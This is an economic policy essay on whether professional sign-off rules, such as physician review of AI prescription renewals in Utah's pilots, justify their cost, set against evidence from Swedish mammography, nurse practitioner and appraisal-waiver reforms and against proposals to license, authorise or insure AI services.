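A reviewer may have information that the system lacks. A nurse may notice that a patient seems confused, or a family doctor may know that the patient stopped taking a drug months ago. Simulated cases can't measure this advantage because they make the same facts available to people and software. Former Cigna doctors complained that claims marked for refusal lacked even basic information about the patient. Reviewers need time to obtain such information and add it to the system's data, so this advantage is a reason for a longer review rather than a quick signature. The advantage also shrinks as software gets access to more of the patient's record.

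Another argument is that some errors are much worse than others. If an error the reviewer prevents does 20 times as much harm as one the reviewer adds, the limit on f becomes 20 times as high. At an AI error rate of 1%, review would then be worthwhile if the reviewer spoiled fewer than 10% of the correct answers. *Flow-by-Flow* adds that the number of serious failures can rise even as AI becomes more accurate. An error rate of 1% on 10,000 cases produces 100 errors, while 0.2% on 100,000 cases produces 200.

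However, reviewers are most likely to miss rare errors, because they check less carefully when the system is nearly always right. Reviewing only the unusual or dangerous cases, with more time for each, may therefore prevent more harm than a brief look at every case. Utah's draft would not allow this outside a temporary agreement.

People also need practice to keep their skills. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Before clinics introduced AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4% of procedures. Afterward, they found them in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI.

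This evidence of lost skill is weaker than it looks. Margondai and colleagues note that only 19 doctors took part, that the patients seen before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that two other measures of detection did not fall significantly.

Gan and Gan also model the problem mathematically. In their example, an organisation with a very good automated checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8% for one with a less informative checker. But the organisation with the better checker stops paying for routine practice, so when the checker first fails, its staff catch 21.5% of errors, compared with 75% at the other organisation. The figures come from assumptions rather than observation, but the incentive to stop paying for practice is realistic.

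Some regulators already require professionals to practice their skills. An American nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter to remain active, and an airline pilot needs three take-offs and landings within 90 days. Similar rules for physicians could require them to diagnose some cases without AI or train on simulated ones. At $200 an hour, 40 hours of practice a year would cost $8,000 per physician. For a physician who oversees 100,000 cases a year, that is 8 cents per case, compared with $10 for a 3-minute review of each. The need to keep up skills is therefore a good reason to require practice rather than a signature on every case.

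### How liability affects the length of a review

A clinician who could lose a lawsuit has a reason to review for longer than the law requires. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked 652 adults to read about a radiologist accused of missing a brain bleed. The researchers varied what the readers learned about AI and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. They counted a "no" as siding with the patient.

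| What the readers learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| The AI flagged the bleed, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |

Overruling a correct flag made the radiologist look worse. Liability can therefore lead a radiologist to look at a flagged scan for longer, but it can also lead them to accept the flag and order another test. Telling readers about false alarms removed the disadvantage in this case but made little difference in a parallel case about a missed cancer.

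The order of the reading also matters. In a second study, by Bernstein and colleagues (2026), about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it before seeing the AI's result. As Nonalgorithmic notes, a jury decides what was reasonable case by case. Real jurors also hear from experts and discuss the evidence, so the exact percentages may not carry over to court.

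The financial value of the extra reading depends on how long it takes. Suppose one scan in 50,000 leads to a lawsuit over a missed finding that the AI had flagged, and losing costs $1 million. If an extra reading reduces the chance of losing from 75% to 53%, it saves an average of $4.40 per scan. At $200 an hour, an extra minute of reading costs $3.33, so it would be worthwhile. Four extra minutes would cost $13.33, which would be worthwhile only if they also prevented enough errors to justify the difference.

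The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in *Policy Work* that it wants to place responsibility "where the real decision was made". Utah's draft would presume that a clinician who acts on a wrong AI output met the standard of care if the system showed nothing that could reasonably have revealed the error. A patient could overcome this presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have noticed the error.

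This could discourage software makers from displaying the evidence behind a recommendation, because a clinician who sees only the conclusion has less to read and fewer warning signs to miss. The draft's definition of meaningful review partly prevents this, because a clinician with too little information to judge the output does not count as having reviewed it.

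## What happens to cost and quality when a sign-off rule is relaxed?

Utah's prescription-renewal pilot is the best-known attempt to remove a professional's approval, but Tanner reported that a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request in November 2026. The pilot's results so far therefore describe AI working under full review. Evidence on removing a human step comes from older or narrower changes. A Swedish trial dropped the second reader for most mammograms, some US states let nurse practitioners work without a physician's supervision, and some mortgage lenders skip the appraisal.

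### What Utah agreed to waive

In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state promised not to treat prescription renewals by Doctronic's AI as unlicensed practice for 12 months, provided the company follows its safety plan. The state also promised not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI authorised. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, and the service opened the following January.

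A physician's name stays on every prescription. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, physicians approve each order either directly or through the protocol they set for the AI. The waiver would eventually let them stop reviewing most cases individually.

Utah can waive only its own rules. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) notes that federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

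To use the service, a patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The program compares the photograph with a national database of prescriptions and passes the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. Otherwise, it asks the patient medical questions and decides whether to recommend a renewal. The list of eligible drugs began with about 190, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excludes controlled substances and injections, and the state has since removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide.

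The agreement sets out three phases. The costs below assume, as before, a 3-minute review by a physician who costs $200 an hour.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | Cost per renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | $10 |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | $10 |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | $0.50 to $1 |

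The signed text requires review of every case through phase two. That is stricter than the schedule in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, which requires review of only a 10% sample in phase two.

The state later lengthened phase one. Each group of medications now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can advance, and the state must approve the move. This makes statistical sense, because 250 cases reveal little about rare errors. If a program handles n cases without a serious error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level, which is 1.2% for 250 cases. In the earlier example, review stopped being worth its cost once errors were rarer than one in 800. Utah would need about 2,400 cases in a row without an error to show that the AI had reached that level.

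### The first five months

The state published results in May 2026. Of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewal for 72 and escalated 28 to a physician, for example because the patient needed new lab work.

The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, or about 66 of the 72. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the other cases the physician wanted more information, such as lab results. A second physician reviewed those cases and usually thought the renewal was appropriate. At least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals, or all but about two of the 72.

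The 97% agreement rate is biased in the AI's favor because only the cases that the first physician questioned went to a second one. The second opinion could therefore raise the rate but never lower it. A fairer test would also send some of the approved renewals to a second physician and count how many that physician questioned.

Physicians considered about nine of the 28 escalations (31%) overly cautious. The state said it welcomed overcaution in a new system and was not rushing to reduce it. However, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more.

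The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small. They also judged each case from information the AI had gathered, so they might not notice if it had failed to ask an important question. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is encouraging, but physicians who see the same incomplete history can agree and both be wrong. The state has begun an independent evaluation.

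There is less evidence on patients' health. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. According to Doctronic's own analyses, disagreements between its AI and physicians carried no more than "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who attacked the system found weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

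### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. They had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day because a physician was reviewing every renewal and the state could cancel the pilot at any time.

That reply answered the board's concern about phase one but not about phase three, when physicians would no longer see most renewals. The two sides have since set up a joint working group. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

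Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that physicians also use the expiry of a prescription to bring patients in for a check-up. If the AI renews the drug, the patient may miss a blood pressure reading or a cancer screening. An agreement rate would not reveal this loss, because the renewal itself may be correct.

The state replies that ordinary renewals are often less careful than the board suggests. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes clinics where a covering clinician works through a queue of requests with little individual review. Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's authorisation, usually for 30 days. However, the office concedes that missing records matter most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

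### A $4 renewal

Doctronic charges patients $4 per renewal, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. A video visit with one of its physicians costs $39, so a patient who would otherwise have booked one saves $35. A patient whose own doctor renews prescriptions without a visit or a fee saves no money but may save time.

At $200 an hour, $4 pays for 72 seconds of a physician's time. Either the reviews are very short or cheap, or Doctronic is subsidising phase one. Either way, the price doesn't show how much removing the physician saves, because patients paid it while physicians still reviewed everything.

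Escalation limits the saving in phase three. If 28% of requests still go to a physician for 3 minutes each, the average cost across all requests is $2.80. Sampling 5% to 10% of the other 72% adds $0.36 to $0.72. Physician time would then cost $3.16 to $3.52 per request, mostly for escalations, compared with $10 under full review. Eliminating overly cautious escalations would save another $0.87 per request. Escalated cases are probably harder than average and may take longer than 3 minutes, so the cost could be higher.

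The waiver also comes with conditions that cost money. The company must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure itself, report monthly and submit to audits. If these duties cost $150,000 a year, they would add $60 per renewal at 2,500 renewals a year and $1.50 at 100,000. Like per-system oversight, they cost less per renewal as volume grows, so a small pilot makes automation look more expensive than it would be in a large service.

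In its May memo, the office also proposed bringing physicians back for some drugs. Patients on the blood thinner apixaban would see a physician around day 90 and twice a year after that, with current lab results on file. Patients on long-term prednisone, a steroid, would see one at day 60 and then every quarter. At $39 each, first-year visits would cost $78 for apixaban (two visits) and $156 for prednisone (four visits), compared with $20 for five $4 renewals. Some patients would have seen a doctor anyway, so not all of the cost of these visits is extra.

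For patients in general, the memo recommended that Doctronic encourage access to their health records or offer a free telehealth appointment, but let them decline both. A requirement would have been safer in principle, but it would have excluded some of the people with the most to gain, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary-care provider.

The memo also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which said the company could not be held liable for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. If a company can avoid paying for its errors, part of the apparent saving is a cost shifted to patients. The office proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewal decisions.

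### Acne treatment

A second kind of pilot began on 5 October 2026. Nolla Health's AI examines photographs of a patient's face, diagnoses mild to moderate acne and recommends a cream or gel. Unlike Doctronic, it can start a new treatment. It may not treat children, pregnant patients or severe cases, or prescribe pills. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) gives a starting price of $4.99 a month.

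KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that physicians will check the first 100 patients' prescriptions before the pharmacy receives them, and those of roughly the next 500 patients afterwards. In the first stage, the state's rules require two independent physicians to approve each prescription, although an ordinary acne prescription needs only one. If each review takes 3 minutes, the two cost $20 in total, which equals four months of subscription fees.

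At $10 per review, reviewing 100 patients twice and 500 once costs $7,000 if each has one prescription, which is small for the company as a whole. The share of cases that physicians review permanently affects cost much more. A service with 100,000 prescriptions a year would pay $1 million for full review and $100,000 for the minimum 10% sample.

To leave the first stage, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a condition that should have stopped it from prescribing. Doctronic's system would fall short of the 95% threshold if only the first physician's opinion counted (91% agreement), but would meet it if the second opinion were included (97%).

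A severe incident sends the pilot back to full review, so Nolla needs access to far more reviewers than a 10% sample uses, or it must stop taking patients until it finds them. Patients can also request a free telehealth consultation at any hour, which adds to staffing costs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) prohibits Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm from the AI's output, which avoids the problem the state found in Doctronic's terms.

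Utah has also approved renewal pilots by Legion Health and August AI, and *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) mentions another pilot for physical therapy after childbirth. None has yet published results from a phase without prior review.

### One reader instead of two in Sweden

Swedish screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. In a randomised trial of about 106,000 women, half received this standard reading. For the other half, an AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

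The trial removed the second reading for most women, but a radiologist still read every mammogram, and radiologists decided whom to call back for more tests.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) published the interim results for about 80,000 women. Radiologists made roughly 46,000 readings in the AI group and 83,000 in the other group. That is 44% fewer, or about 1.2 readings per woman instead of 2.1. If a reading takes a minute and a radiologist costs $200 an hour, this saves about $3 per woman. A screening programme would save money on reading only if the software costs less than that per woman.

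Quality did not fall when AI supported mammography screening. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers and colleagues (2026) found that screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the group without AI. The AI group had no more false alarms. The remaining cancers, which appeared between screenings, were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance.

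The AI both directed the second reader to the riskiest scans and helped the first reader with its marks, so the trial cannot show which of these led to the improvement. The trial also did not measure deaths. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would never have harmed the patient, although it is reassuring that cancers found between screenings did not increase.

Swedish women do not pay for screening, so any saving goes to the public health service, which could use the radiologists' time to shorten waiting lists. American clinics usually have only one reader, and removing that reader would be a much larger step than the one the trial tested.

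### Nurse practitioners without a supervising physician

Many US states used to require physicians to supervise nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training) or reserved some prescribing for physicians. States relaxed these rules at different times, which lets economists compare prices under strict and loose rules. Patients still see a qualified person for the whole visit, so this evidence is about changing who may sign off, not about removing the sign-off requirement.

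Kleiner, Marier and colleagues (2016), in *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements*, used insurance claims to study well-child visits, which are routine check-ups for healthy children. Stricter licensing rules raised the price of a visit by 3% to 16%, so relaxing them reduces it by 3% to 14% from the higher price. The study found no effect on infant mortality or malpractice premiums.

The price effect is small compared with the savings in the worked examples on AI review, probably because the nurse practitioner's time still has to be paid for. Infant mortality is a crude measure of check-up quality, since very few children die because of a poor check-up.

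Later research found both benefits and costs. Traczynski and Udalova (2018), in *Nurse practitioner independence, health care utilization, and health outcomes*, found that nurse practitioner independence led to more routine check-ups and fewer emergency visits for conditions that primary care can manage. Easier access may therefore improve health even if individual visits are no better.

Chan and Chen (2022), in *The Productivity of Professions*, found less favourable results in 44 emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration. They compared patients seen by nurse practitioners with patients seen by physicians, where the assignment depended largely on who was on duty. Nurse practitioners working without supervision kept patients 11% longer and raised the cost of emergency care by 7%. Preventable hospital admissions within 30 days rose by 20%. The extra care cost more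 than was saved through nurse practitioners' lower wages.

The studies do not contradict each other, because emergency patients are harder to diagnose than healthy children. Chan and Chen also found more variation within each profession than between the two professions. The nurse practitioner did better than the physician in 38% of random pairings. A licence is therefore a rough guide to who will do good work, and measuring the results of each person or program would be more informative.

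### Mortgages without an appraisal

The mortgage buyers Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac began waiving appraisals for some loans in the 2010s. The lender enters the application into the buyer's software, which compares the home's price or estimated value with earlier appraisals and sales. If the software accepts the value, the lender can make the loan without an appraisal.

Borrowers normally pay for the appraisal, often several hundred dollars, so a waiver saves them that fee. Fannie Mae estimated in 2024 that its alternatives to traditional appraisals had saved borrowers more than $2.5 billion since early 2020. Borrowers who get a waiver also avoid waiting for an appraiser to visit.

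Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac take over part of the appraiser's job and generally give up the right to make the lender buy back a loan because the valuation was wrong. They therefore bear more of the loss if the software overvalues a house and the borrower defaults. Some loans use a visit by someone who collects data about the property but gives no opinion of its value. The visit costs less than an appraisal but offsets part of the savings.

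Human appraisal was not a very strict check even before the rule was relaxed. Calem, Lambie-Hanson and Nakamura (2015), in *Information Losses in Home Purchase Appraisals*, found that fewer than 10% of appraisals came in below the agreed price, while about 30% matched it exactly. Appraisers know the price before they start, and a low figure can stop the sale. Even so, a buyer can use a low appraisal to negotiate, and loses that chance if the appraisal is waived.

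Appraisers' groups warn that waivers will cause losses when prices fall. Comparing default rates is not conclusive, because the software at first offered waivers mainly to borrowers with large down payments, who default less anyway. House prices also rose for much of the period, which hides valuations that were too high. From 2025 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac extended waivers to purchase loans of up to 90% of the home's value, or 97% with an inspection, which leaves less equity to absorb an error in the valuation.

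### Who received the savings

| Change | Human step removed | Human step kept | Who saves | Cost that came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah renewals (planned) | Review of most renewals | Escalations and samples | Patients, if the price stays low | Insurance, audits, physician visits |
| Swedish mammograms | Second reading of most scans | One reading of every scan | The health service | Software |
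| Nurse practitioners | Physician's supervision | The nurse practitioner's visit | Insurers and patients | Extra care in some emergency departments |
| Appraisal waivers | The appraiser's valuation | Sometimes a data collector's visit | Borrowers | Risk of overvaluation |

Customers benefit most clearly when they used to pay separately for the human step. A borrower no longer pays the appraisal fee, but an insured patient may see the savings from a cheaper check-up only through slightly lower premiums, if at all. Payment rules can also make the automated service more expensive. Medicare, for example, pays more for the autonomous retinal test than for a physician's reading.

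In Sweden and in mortgage lending, software also determined which cases skipped the human step. The Swedish trial kept the second reader for the riskiest scans, and lenders still order appraisals when the software's estimate of the value is uncertain. Utah's escalation rules are similar, but no one yet knows how well they work without a physician checking the renewals they don't escalate. Phase two would start to provide evidence, because physicians would still review every renewal but could no longer correct it before it reached the pharmacy.

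## Could the licence or the responsibility pass to an AI system or its maker?

A signature on a prescription or an audit gives the client someone to hold responsible if the work is wrong. This is useful even when the signer is poor at catching errors. Several proposals would replace the signer with a licensed company, an authorised AI function or an insurance policy.

### What a signature supplies besides checking

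A professional who signs bad work can lose the right to practise and the income that depends on it. The lawyer in *Farris* lost the case and his fee for it. A regulator can fine or close a company, but its owners may be able to start another.

The client can also sue the signer, who often carries insurance that can pay more than the signer's own savings would cover. A court or licensing board can also ask the signer to explain the decision, but the explanation is worth little if the signer never considered the case. For example, a Cigna doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a refusal could hardly have given reasons for it.

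Accountability does not depend on a fixed amount of time per case. Garfield's solicitors would still answer for every document if they checked only a sample. Adding compensation for errors to the earlier cost formula gives

C = a + s·t·w + m + F/N

where m is the average compensation per case, whether the operator pays it as damages or as an insurance premium. Better AI reduces m because it makes fewer errors.

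### Licensing the company

The Cicero Institute's model state bill, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), would license companies to provide medical care through AI. The highest class of licence would let the AI diagnose, treat and prescribe without a person supervising each case. The institute posted version 2.1 on 25 September, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). The details below come from version 2.0, published in August.

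The state would have 90 days to decide on a complete application. If it missed the deadline, the company would get a provisional licence for up to 90 days by swearing that it met the insurance and safety requirements. An ordinary provisional licence would last two years, during which the state could limit the number of patients or have physicians confirm a set number of decisions. To get a full licence, the AI would have to perform at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". The benchmarks may, but need not, include results for particular groups of patients, so an AI could pass on average while doing worse than a doctor for some groups.

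The bill makes it easier to sue and collect. Companies must carry malpractice insurance comparable to a human specialist's, for example $1 million per incident and $3 million in total, plus a bond of at least $50,000. Under the bill, the amount should reflect the number of patients. This matters a lot for software, because a single fault that harmed 1,000 patients by $10,000 each would cause $10 million in losses.

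But the bill also caps damages for pain and other non-economic harm during the provisional period, except in cases such as gross negligence. A retired patient with no wages to lose could recover much less under the cap. The cap lowers m for the company without preventing any errors.

The company would face any discipline. Each company would have to name a physician as medical director, but that role alone would not make the physician liable for the AI's decisions. Other licensing boards could not restrict the use of a licensed service. A new rule that materially restricted these services would need six votes on a nine-member advisory board, so four members could block it. The state would also have to show substantial evidence of a safety risk and choose the least restrictive remedy. In one respect, disciplining a company works better than disciplining a doctor, because correcting the software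 protects every later patient.

The bill relies on records instead of explanations. Companies must keep a copy of each version of their software for two years so that investigators can replay a decision. But this requirement does not cover components the company cannot access, such as another firm's general-purpose language model. If that model made the decision, the replay could leave out the most important part.

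The Cicero Institute argues that patients already wait months for specialists and use consumer apps with no oversight, so a licence would give them more protection than they have now. It also says the bill would prevent doctors from using regulation to protect their incomes. Nonalgorithmic replies that the damages cap, the two-thirds rule and the insurance mandates serve AI companies' economic interests. Both points about self-interest are fair, but they don't show whether the service would be safe.

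### State and federal bills

Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, but neither passed. The Iowa General Assembly's *House Study Bill 766* contained the same 90-day deadline and two-thirds rule. It gave licensing decisions to an 11-member board, while the August model bill leaves them to a state official and makes the board advisory. Both bills would allow AI to prescribe drugs other than controlled substances. The proposal may return, since ALEC, a group that circulates model laws among state legislators, has a draft of it on its website, titled the *Clinical AI Services Act*.

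State laws alone might not be enough to let AI prescribe, because federal law requires a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law". The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill by Representative David Schweikert that has not become law, would let AI count as such a practitioner if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. The bill would not create a state licence or establish who pays for errors. The Cicero bill's Class A licence would not be enough on its own to qualify, because it is for services that do not rely on FDA clearance.

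Other proposals would make licensing federal. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes one that asks Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight. A national licence would let a company pay for one approval instead of up to 50. The Cicero bill would instead reduce this duplication by generally requiring a state to accept a licence from another state with similar rules. Companies would then have a reason to apply first wherever approval was easiest, although a state could refuse a licence issued by a state with materially weaker protections.

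### Authorising a function

The American Medical Association (AMA) opposes treating AI as a doctor. *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), submitted to the AMA in March, called for model laws against using AI as a substitute prescriber and against independent licences for AI "providers". In June the AMA adopted policies under which AI should assist physicians and not make decisions on its own.

Its October framework is more open to autonomy. According to Nonalgorithmic, it calls for AI to earn clinical authority through evidence and keep it through demonstrated performance. The framework defines "licensure" as "authorization for an AI system to operate in a defined clinical capacity", which is not a licence to practise medicine. Under that definition, a regulator might let a program renew a blood pressure drug at the same dose but not change the dose.

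*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a way to give software permission to act in clinical care. It classifies each combination of task and action on a five-level scale, from providing information to adaptive autonomous management. The main distinction between levels is whether a person must authorise each case before the software acts. An "automation scope of practice" would record what the software may do and under what conditions, and a safety case would set out the evidence for it. If the conditions no longer held, the hospital could withdraw the permission or move the software to a lower level. Liu and Liu note that their examples do not show that any system is safe enough to act alone.

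Authorising an AI system does not settle who would pay damages or answer questions about its work, so the AMA published a separate brief on liability on 29 October. The brief assigns responsibility according to "each party's authority, access to information, and ability to prevent or mitigate harm". It holds developers responsible for what they build, health systems for where and how they use it, and physicians for the judgement they can meaningfully exercise.

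The AMA is concerned that physicians will take the blame for software they cannot inspect. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* describes this as a "no-win" position for physicians, who must rely on opaque tools but remain fully accountable for the results. The AMA also wants to limit physicians' liability for AI errors, which would benefit its members.

Under the brief's test, a physician with ten seconds per case would bear little of the blame, and more would fall on the health system that set the pace. The health system could then allow more time or seek permission to remove the physician. Dividing responsibility three ways could make an injured patient's lawsuit slower and more expensive, because each party can blame the other two. Juries may also divide the blame differently, as the mock-jury studies of radiologists suggest.

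### Keeping and strengthening human review

Some consumer and labour groups want humans to keep making the decisions. Public Citizen, a consumer group, opposed Utah's prescription-renewal pilot, and National Nurses United, a nurses' union, argues that AI should not replace nurses' judgement and hands-on assessment. The union has an interest in protecting its members' jobs, but nurses can also notice things about a patient that never reach the software.

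Mississippi's *House Bill 1717* (2026), as introduced, would require a licensed clinician to review and approve any AI output that materially contributes to a diagnosis, treatment plan, order or clinical note. Secure logs would record who reviewed each output. The logs would cost very little per case and would let a patient or licensing board identify the reviewer, but they would not show whether the clinician had thought about the case.

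Suppose a law requiring stronger review raises the review time from 3 minutes to 10, at $200 an hour, and the share of errors that clinicians catch rises from 50% to 80%. The extra time costs $23.33 per case. If each missed error causes $10,000 of harm, the change is worthwhile only when the AI errs in more than about one case in 130. The advocates of stronger review could well be right to ask for it when a system errs more often than that.

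### Insurance instead of review

Amir and colleagues propose that AI legal services carry insurance instead of having a lawyer review each case. A client harmed by bad advice would claim directly from the insurer through a standard process, without having to prove how the software failed. In one of their examples, an error causes a court to dismiss a $5,000 small claim. The insurance covers the client's full loss, and the AI company pays the first $1,000 as a deductible.

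The insurer would set acceptable error rates for different tasks and monitor them through automated audits, random samples and complaints. A company with frequent errors would pay higher premiums. Some cyber insurers already scan their customers' systems and threaten to double the premium for those that install risky software. Cover could start with errors that are easy to identify, such as missed deadlines, and expand as insurers learned what other errors cost.

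Insurance premiums depend on how much is at stake, while the cost of review depends mainly on how long it takes. Suppose the AI loses one case in 1,000 that the client would otherwise have won. The average loss per case is 5 cents for a claim over a $50 airline ticket and $500 for a $500,000 claim. If a lawyer at $300 an hour needs 3 minutes to review a case and catches 80% of the errors, the $15 review pays for itself only on claims above $18,750. Insurance therefore suits small claims best. Covering court penalties would cost more than covering the ticket. If one case in 10,000 led to a $10,000 penalty, this would add an average of $1 per case.

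Insurance claims would still take human time, because someone has to decide whether the client would have won. If one case in 1,000 leads to a claim and a lawyer spends two hours on each claim, this adds 60 cents to the cost of each case. Insurance also does not make unauthorised practice legal. A legislature or court would still have to relax the ban, and could require insurance as a condition.

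If insurance replaced the signature, it would compensate clients well and penalise careless companies through higher premiums, but a client might never learn what went wrong.

### When one model serves everyone

Insurance works best when losses are independent, meaning that a loss for one client doesn't make a loss for the next more likely. Different lawyers sometimes make the same mistake, but one faulty update to an AI model can affect every client at once. Amir and colleagues point out that young companies with few assets can serve thousands of people, and could not pay for errors on that scale themselves.

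Suppose a service handles 100,000 cases a year and an average of 100 go wrong, each costing $5,000. The expected loss is $500,000 a year, or $5 per case. If the errors are independent, more than 130 in one year would be very unlikely, so $650,000 would cover almost any year.

Suppose instead that the errors come from faulty updates that occur one year in ten and spoil 1,000 cases. The average annual loss is the same, but a bad year costs $5 million. An insurer that collects $500,000 in premiums needs access to another $4.5 million to cover that year. If keeping that money available costs 10% a year, doing so adds $4.50 per case, compared with 15 cents when errors are independent.

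More generally, if the errors in any two cases have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of total losses is

√(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

times what it would be with independent errors. With 100,000 cases and a correlation of only 0.01, it is about 32 times as large. Adding customers who use the same model does not solve this problem. An insurer could cover services that use different models, or require companies to test updates on a few clients first. It could also cap its total payments, but then some clients would get nothing in the worst year.

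Reviewing a random sample of cases could limit the damage. In a bad year, one case in 100 goes wrong. A lawyer who checked 20 random cases a week, and recognised any errors in them, would find the first error after about five weeks on average. Stopping the service then would reduce the loss from $5 million to about $500,000. At 3 minutes per case, the checks would cost about $15,000 a year, or 15 cents for each case the service handles. An insurer would therefore probably insist on some human review even if the law did not.

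### What each arrangement would cost

The table compares the arrangements for a hypothetical medical service whose AI costs nothing to run. The AI makes one error in 10,000 cases, and each error costs $10,000. A full review costs $10 and catches 80% of errors. Sample reviews only measure quality. The insurer adds 30% to expected losses to cover its own costs, before any charge for correlated errors.

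| Arrangement | Fixed cost per year | Review per case | Compensation per case | Total per case at 10,000 cases a year | Total per case at 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on every case | none | $10.00 | $0.20 | $10.20 | $10.20 |
| Licensed company | $600,000 | none | $1.00 | $61.00 | $1.60 |
| Authorised function, 10% sample | $300,000 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $32.00 | $2.30 |
| Insurance, 1% sample | none | $0.10 | $1.30 | $1.40 | $1.40 |

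With these figures, licensing the company becomes cheaper than signing every case at about 65,000 cases a year. Companies with fewer cases would pay more than they do under per-case review, so a licence could favour large companies. Insurance would remain cheaper than signatures unless correlated errors added more than $8.80 per case.

The result changes if the AI is less reliable. At one error in 100 cases, the premium without full review would be $130 per case, while reviewing every case would reduce the premium to $26 and the total to $36. At one error in 100,000, the premium would be 13 cents and the 1% sample would add 10 cents, for a minimum of 23 cents per case.

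## How much automation do these rules hold back across the economy?

About a fifth of American workers hold a licence, but sign-off rules probably reserve a much smaller share of all working time for licence holders. The rules could still hold back a lot of automation if the people who can sign become scarce.

### How many workers hold a licence

In 2025, 21.6% of employed people in the US, or about 35 million, had a licence, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*.

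| Occupations | Share with a licence | Licence holders |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare practitioners and technical staff | 71.3% | 7.4 million |
| Legal | 59.8% | 1.1 million |
| Education and libraries | 48.3% | 4.6 million |
| Architecture and engineering | 19.1% | 0.7 million |
| Business and financial operations | 17.3% | 1.8 million |
| Construction and extraction | 16.3% | 1.4 million |
| Transport and moving | 15.6% | 1.9 million |
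| Computing and mathematics | 6.4% | 0.4 million |

Some of these people do not need the licence for their current job. LMI Institute's *Professional Certifications and Licenses Increase Earnings and Reduce Unemployment, New Data Shows* gives a figure of 84.4% for 2018, apparently the share of people with a licence or certification whose job required it. If that share applied to licences today, about 18% of workers would hold a licence their job requires.

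Even 18% overstates the reach of sign-off rules, because many licensed jobs are manual. More than 10 million of the 35 million licence holders work in services, construction, repair, production or transport. An electrician, for example, needs a licence to wire a house but has no AI draft to approve. Teachers also need a licence to teach a class, but they do not sign off each lesson.

The count also misses some people the rules affect. A paralegal or junior auditor may have no licence but still produce work that needs someone else's signature.

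### An estimate for lawyers

Nobody appears to have measured how much of lawyers' time goes into work that legally needs a lawyer's signature. A rough estimate can start from *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026), which used a language model to score 19,265 job task descriptions on how far each task involves producing something, such as a report, rather than judging it. White-collar occupations averaged 62% producing and 38% judging. Four people independently scored 200 of the tasks, and their average was close to the model's scores, though they often disagreed with each other.

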